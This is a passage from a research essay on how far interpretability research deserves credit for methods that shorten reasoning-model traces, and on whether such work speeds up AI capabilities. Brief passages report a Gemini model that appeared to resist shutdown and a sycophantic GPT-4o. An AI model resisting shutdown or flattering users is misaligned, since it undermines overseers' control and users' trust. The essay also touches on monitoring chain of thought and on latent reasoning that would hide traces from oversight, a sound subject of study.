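The January 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of this research shortens traces. Its discussion of overthinking has three parts. Two cover patterns visible without looking inside the model, such as accuracy that rises and then falls with trace length, and models that fail to stop after a correct answer. The third covers mechanisms and cites five studies.

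Three of the five also offer a way to save tokens. As described in earlier sections, SEAL and Manifold Steering use averaged directions, and the third uses a probe to judge intermediate answers. None of these savings comes from a traced circuit. The other two are mainly explanatory. One identifies directions associated with different kinds of reasoning, and the other attributes overthinking to a conflict between the model's first quick answer and its later reasoning. The survey concludes that the field has not fully moved from description to systematic understanding, and lists applied interpretability as a direction for future work.

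### A traced circuit that shortens traces

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce some behavior. Researchers trace one by starting from a word the model is about to write and working backwards to the features that raise that word's score. Most uses of this technique on reasoning have aims other than efficiency. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses traced graphs to check whether reasoning steps are correct, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses them to find reasoning that does not match the model's computation.

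At least one traced circuit has led to shorter traces. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the mathematics model it came from. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes every position separately. They replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the mathematics model's, then trained sparse adapters to supply the difference. The resulting model writes traces as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovers 50–90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Its adapters have about 229,000 features, each reflecting something that reasoning training changed.

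They traced a "Wait" that the copy writes after correctly concluding that two numbers add to 70. The strongest contributors were features that directly promote hesitation words. These drew on features active at the prompt's formatting tokens, which are the same for every question. The answer "70" contributed little, and no adapter feature seemed to check the result or represent uncertainty. The graph leaves out the older model's calculations, so a check could still happen there.

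To test this account, Hu, Ward and colleagues collected all 4,812 features that have "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens they promote most, and all 811 that respond mainly to fixed positions in the prompt. Together these make up 2.4% of the adapter features.

| Change to the copy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 7,800 |
| Remove the hesitation features | 1.5 | Shorter |
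| Remove both kinds | 0.5 | 3,500 |

Removing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH500, AMC 2023 and GPQA-Diamond, and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Partly suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its traces, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

Reading traces could hardly have revealed the prompt features, since nothing in the text suggests that formatting tokens help to trigger hesitation. The larger group is closer to a word list, because Hu, Ward and colleagues selected it by the words it promotes, and removing it lowers the scores of those words. They acknowledge that existing methods shorten traces with better results, and their main experiments don't include a word ban. On AIME 2025, NoWait's ban also reduced the same reasoning model's correct answers by a little over a fifth, although 30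 problems are too few for a close comparison. Banning the four selection words in both the copy and the original would show how much of the saving depends on the circuit.

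## Who would have found the savings anyway

How much credit interpretability research deserves for these savings depends on who had each idea first, what other people were about to try, and whether reading traces counts as interpretability.

### The order of discovery

The dates of four early papers give a rough history.

| Date | Result | What the researchers worked from |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Chen, Xu and colleagues measure overthinking | Answers in the text of traces |
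| January 2025 | A logit penalty on words that open a change of approach | Text of traces |
| April 2025 | SEAL steers models away from reflection and transition steps | Keyword labels and activations |
| June 2025 | NoWait bans a list of hesitation words | Word counts in traces |

The January penalty was designed to stop models from abandoning promising approaches too early, in order to improve accuracy rather than shorten traces. Later methods used the same tool to save tokens.

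Nobody needed activations to discover that reasoning models waste tokens, or to think of lowering the scores of the words involved, because both ideas were public before SEAL. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) describes this as the usual pattern, in which interpretability explains a phenomenon after behavioral tests have revealed it. One of its examples is grokking, where a network begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Another is the sudden ability of models in training to copy a random series of tokens. Researchers could see that ability by testing for it, and interpretability research then linked it to induction heads, which are attention heads that match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy what followed it.

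The dates are much weaker evidence about NoWait. It appeared two months after SEAL. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already tested a logit penalty on words such as "wait" as a baseline for SEAL, so a paper about steering already included a text-only way of suppressing reflection. Wang, Feng and colleagues took NoWait's list from word counts, so they didn't need SEAL's activations, but the order of publication can't show whether SEAL influenced them.

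Publication dates are also a poor guide to when people had an idea. Two papers that appear two months apart were probably in progress at the same time, and a company may use a method for a year without publishing it. The closeness of the dates is more informative than their order, because when several groups arrive at similar ideas within six months, losing any one group would probably have delayed the idea by weeks or months.

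That reasoning doesn't apply to findings that no one else was close to making, such as the prompt features that Hu, Ward and colleagues linked to "Wait". Credit for that discovery seems to go to internal interpretability, even if simply banning the word turns out to save as many tokens.

### Does understanding networks make them more capable?

AI safety researchers were arguing about a broader version of this question before reasoning models existed. They worried that research meant to make AI safer would also speed up its development. They were mainly concerned with whether to publish, but that raised the same factual question of how much models improve because someone has looked inside them.

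*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) lists several routes by which this could happen. A study of a network's internals might directly produce a better design, or give another researcher the idea for one. Its tools might also speed up development, for instance by letting engineers check, without a long series of tests, whether a model has learned a concept. All three routes have counterparts in the research on shorter traces. SEAL and CREST (the method that steers selected attention heads) use internals directly. Sinii and colleagues' trained vector led them to a useful one-word addition to the prompt. Lotfi and colleagues used output probabilities, which lie between text and internals, to find where quantization had changed a model.

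The best-documented early case concerns model architecture. *Interpretability externalities case study* describes H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a design from December 2022 that replaces most attention with a state space model. For a text of length n, the computation needed for attention grows with n squared, while H3's grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies attention's computation by 100 and H3's by about 13. The difficulty was keeping abilities that attention provides, such as associative recall. A model that has read "a 2, b 5, c 7" and then sees "b" should answer "5", which is what an induction head does. The H3 paper sketches how a two-layer attention model solves this task and credits Anthropic's research on induction heads for inspiring the sketch. The developers of Hyena, a successor to H3, went further and wrote that their work "would not have been possible"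 without research that included mechanistic studies of transformers.

These acknowledgements are good evidence of inspiration but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, since researchers tend to be generous in acknowledgements and seldom consider how else they might have reached the same idea. Later results don't settle the question either. State space layers reached commercial models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano only after several redesigns, so the contribution of the induction-head research is hard to isolate.

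Nate Soares (2023) supports interpretability research but argues, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, that the field would come across serious capability improvements before it understood networks well enough to matter for safety. Soares guesses that the field was not yet close to such insights, but wants researchers to share them only within a network of people who have promised not to use them to advance AI. A commenter on the post argues that most progress has come from tinkering with designs to see what works, and that this gets more expensive as models grow, so developers may turn to interpretability for ideas they can no longer afford to find by trial and error.

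Other researchers thought the effect was close to zero. In a discussion under another of Soares's posts, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), one commenter says that interpretability tools are of a kind known to speed up progress. A second asks for one example of a substantial advance in leading models that interpretability decisively influenced, and puts the field's side effects on capabilities at "pretty much zero". The person who replied named Hyena, but added that it had yet to deliver what it promised.

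A comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post gives a reason to expect such a small effect. Getting more performance out of training is hard, and many people are already trying, so someone studying something else is unlikely to do it by accident. Another participant objects that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to build weapons. But fission was a new phenomenon that few people understood. Long traces are a visible expense that every developer of a reasoning model has reason to reduce, so the argument that many people are already looking is stronger here than it was for AI in general.

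The opposing camps disagreed less about interpretability's past effect on capabilities than their conclusions suggest. Hobbhahn and Chan also judged that studies of particular networks had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened otherwise. They suspected this was because the tools were still too primitive to help with anything, including safety. If so, the effect would grow as the tools improved. But better tools might not change it much if the effect was small because thousands of engineers were competing to find the same gains.

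In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) rejects the premise that interpretability has a thin record of practical gains. Potts cites a 2013 study that used a new way of visualizing image networks to find a classifier with record accuracy. Later, work on induction heads led to better state space models, and the discovery of register tokens improved vision transformers. Potts also argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. For example, researchers studied the limits of how transformers represented word positions, and the replacements they found helped make today's very long inputs possible. Reasoning models depend on that advance because a trace of 20,000 tokens has to fit in the model's context.

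Much of this case rests on a generous definition of interpretability. Potts includes "free-form, ad hoc analyses", even those that rely on intuition and trial and error. By that standard, an engineer who notices that a model keeps writing "Wait" is doing interpretability. But Potts applies a stricter standard to safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem in its behavior, found the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Potts concludes that interpretability still has no safety successes, because as far as the public knows, nobody used circuits, weights or activations. If free-form analysis counts as interpretability for efficiency, it should also count for safety.

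### What carries over to reasoning models

Most of this debate took place in 2023, more than a year before o1-preview. The participants mainly compared studying internals with trial and error on architectures. Models did not yet write thousands of tokens of reasoning for every problem, so there was little reason to ask whether reading a model's output could teach the same things. Potts wrote in August 2025 but doesn't discuss reasoning models. The debate therefore hardly considered reading traces, which is the main rival to internal methods for shortening them.

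The debate also treated capability gains as accidental by-products of safety research. But the developers of the steering methods set out to save tokens, and they took mostly techniques from interpretability. A comment on the H3 case shows how easily these techniques move from one purpose to another. The commenter named "activation additions", a form of steering, as the only novel safety method they knew to have come from interpretability. They preferred this research to broad studies of transformers because it aimed to understand a model's values, and so seemed less likely to help capabilities. SEAL performs the same basic operation to shorten traces.

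The evidence supports the general argument that techniques for understanding and controlling a model have more than one use. The claim that work on internals has had a near-zero effect looks too strong if it means no contribution at all, since CREST and VERS have beaten text-only methods in some tests. It is more plausible as a claim about leading models, whose developers describe controlling length with rewards and don't mention interpretability.

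The argument that tinkering is becoming too expensive applies more to training rewards than to word bans. Anyone with an open model can test a word ban in an afternoon, so there is little need for theory. Testing a training reward requires a training run each time. If developers could tell in advance from a model's internals which length penalty would make it collapse into short wrong answers, they might avoid several failed runs. Lee and colleagues studied such collapses without looking at activations, but repeating their experiments on a very large model would cost far more.

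### Whether reading traces is interpretability

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind defines interpretability broadly in its list of promising research areas. Under "reasoning model interpretability" it includes *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches*, the two resampling studies described earlier, both of which work on text. The team justifies this by comparing sentences in a trace to activations. A sentence is an intermediate state between the prompt and the final answer, just as an activation is one between a model's input and its output, and researchers can change either to see what happens.

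The team advises interpretability researchers to try the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought, and it follows this advice in practice. When a Gemini model appeared to resist being shut down, the team read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. A clearer prompt made the model comply every time, and the team stopped without examining any activations.

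A research team has good reason to define its field this way, since it wants to solve problems and it would be silly to avoid an effective method because of its name. The definition is less helpful for assigning credit. If reading traces is interpretability, then so are the counts of "wait" in DeepSeek's report on R1 and the overthinking study by Chen, Xu and colleagues, and the field gets credit for more of the savings. But these are the savings that people outside the field were best placed to find, because finding them takes only text, a script and a reason to care about cost.

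If interpretability is defined so broadly that every developer who reads a trace is doing it, nobody could have found the savings without it, and the question of who would have found them anyway is meaningless. The question makes sense only if we separate the activity of reading traces from the community of people who regard themselves as interpretability researchers. Developers would read traces even if that community didn't exist.

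The narrow definition also has a drawback, because it leaves out text research that developers probably wouldn't have done routinely. The resampling in *Thought Anchors* takes too much compute for everyday use, and the idea came from people used to making causal interventions on activations. If someone uses the paper's distinction between doubting and checking to write a better word list, interpretability researchers will deserve some credit, even though the method doesn't use the network's internals.

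### One saving under two definitions

SEAL's test on MATH500 with sampled tokens can show how much the definition matters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 4,021 tokens without any method, 3,218 with a word penalty and 2,976 with SEAL. SEAL saved 1,045 tokens per problem and the penalty saved 803, so using the activations saved another 242, ignoring SEAL's slightly higher accuracy.

The table compares what interpretability research gets credit for with what would have been missing without it. For illustration, we assume that if interpretability researchers had never worked on the problem, others would have published the word penalty two months later and nobody would have published a steering method within the year.

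| Tokens per problem | Interpretability means internals only | Interpretability includes reading traces |
|---|---|---|
| Saving credited to the field | 242 | 1,045 |
| Missing without the field, months 1–2 | 242 | 1,045 |
| Missing without the field, months 3–12 | 242 | 242 |
| Missing on average over the year | 242 | 376 |

The last figure is (2 × 1,045 + 10 × 242) / 12. The broad definition makes the credited saving more than four times as large but increases the counterfactual contribution by only 55%. The whole credited saving would have been missing under the narrow definition, compared with only about a third of it under the broad one.

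This result depends largely on the two-month delay, which is invented. The average in the right-hand column falls to 242, the same as in the other column, if people outside the field would have published the penalty just as early, and rises to 1,045 if they would have needed the full year. The January 2025 penalty suggests a short delay, since researchers who were reading traces had found a very similar tool before SEAL appeared. Assuming that nobody else would have tried steering probably gives the field too much credit, because adding a vector to an activation was a well-known technique by then.

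Credit is also hard to divide because SEAL's full saving depends on both the traces and the activations. Removing the activations loses 242 of the 1,045 tokens saved, while removing the traces loses all of them because SEAL then has no labels. These losses add up to more than the total saving, so they can't both be shares of it.

The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain, handles this by averaging what each ingredient adds over every order in which they could arrive:

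- Traces first: the traces add 803 tokens, and the activations then add 242.
- Activations first: the activations add 0, and the traces then add 1,045.
- Average: 924 for the traces and 121 for the activations.

This rule gives the activations about 12% of the credit for SEAL's saving in this test. The zero is a little too low, because the confidence direction that Zhang and colleagues found without trace labels also reduced reflection. The activations would get a larger share for a method such as CREST, which beat the word penalty by a wider margin in one model. The rule also covers only how the finished method works, so it can't show who would have found each ingredient, or when.

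### Replies to "they would have done it anyway"

People can easily call an idea obvious after the fact, but even if they are right, finding it sooner has some value. A comment under Soares's request to stop advancing capabilities applies this reasoning to an earlier case. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, may have inspired the developers of AutoGPT, an early AI agent, through its contribution to the published safety report on GPT-4. The commenter guesses that this made no more than a few weeks' difference, because many others were already building similar programs. A contribution of this kind is best measured by how many weeks or months sooner the idea arrives.

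A short head start can still be worth a lot at scale. Suppose a company generates a trillion reasoning tokens a month, and a published finding lets it cut them by 5% two months earlier. Over those two months it avoids generating 100 billion tokens, which would cost $5 million at GPT-6 Astra's output price. The company gets this benefit only if it uses the finding and the 5% comes on top of what its length rewards already save. Developers' published reports give no sign that this has happened, though they might not mention it.

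Research on activations also takes time away from improving text methods, such as the filter that gave Zhuang and colleagues their larger improvement to SEAL. Without internal interpretability, some of the same researchers might have found better text rules sooner. The Google DeepMind team warns of a similar problem with using internals in training, where the alternative is better data or a better training objective, which it calls an "extremely strong baseline". Adding a length reward is one such change to the training objective.

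Another reply is that a company that finds a saving on its own, such as a good word list or reward, may keep it private because it has little reason to share it, while a paper with code lets everyone who runs an open model benefit. A commenter on Soares's post about closing research similarly argues that technology improves mostly through use, as thousands of people make small changes to it. The commenter even accepts that capabilities might arrive six months earlier in exchange for good interpretability tools that everyone can use.

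Research on shorter traces has developed much this way. Zhuang and colleagues improved SEAL's examples, Chang and colleagues collected reflection words from six earlier papers, and Vitenko reran both SEAL and word bans on a newer model. However, this is an argument for open publication rather than for studying activations. NoWait and CALM also spread through papers, and are easier to adopt because a logit penalty needs less access to the model than steering does. Closing interpretability research as Soares proposes would also give up much of this benefit.

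The strongest reply concerns models that don't write out their reasoning. The Google DeepMind team thinks the field will probably move to latent reasoning eventually, in which a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of words, because a vector can carry far more information than a token. Researchers could then no longer count or suppress "Wait", and a judging model would have no trace to read. The team wants interpretability researchers to work on replacements, such as a way to translate the vectors back into words.

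Such a change would rule out most of the trace-analysis methods that compete with internal ones, but some other methods that don't use internals would still work. A developer could still reward correct answers that take fewer latent steps, and a program could still stop the model once its trial answers agree. Internal methods would have to outperform these, and some would first need a new source of labels, because SEAL, ReflCtrl and CREST all find their targets with keywords. Methods that already work without such labels, like the confidence direction or vectors trained by reinforcement learning, seem more likely to succeed.

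Kirin's looped model comes closest to this situation because it does extra computation between words, and its text was still about as useful as its activations for identifying right answers. But the model does write its reasoning in words, so this result is weak evidence about one that doesn't. The Google DeepMind team considers it highly unclear which of today's latent reasoning models resemble the ones developers will eventually use, which makes it difficult to test internal methods for those future models now.
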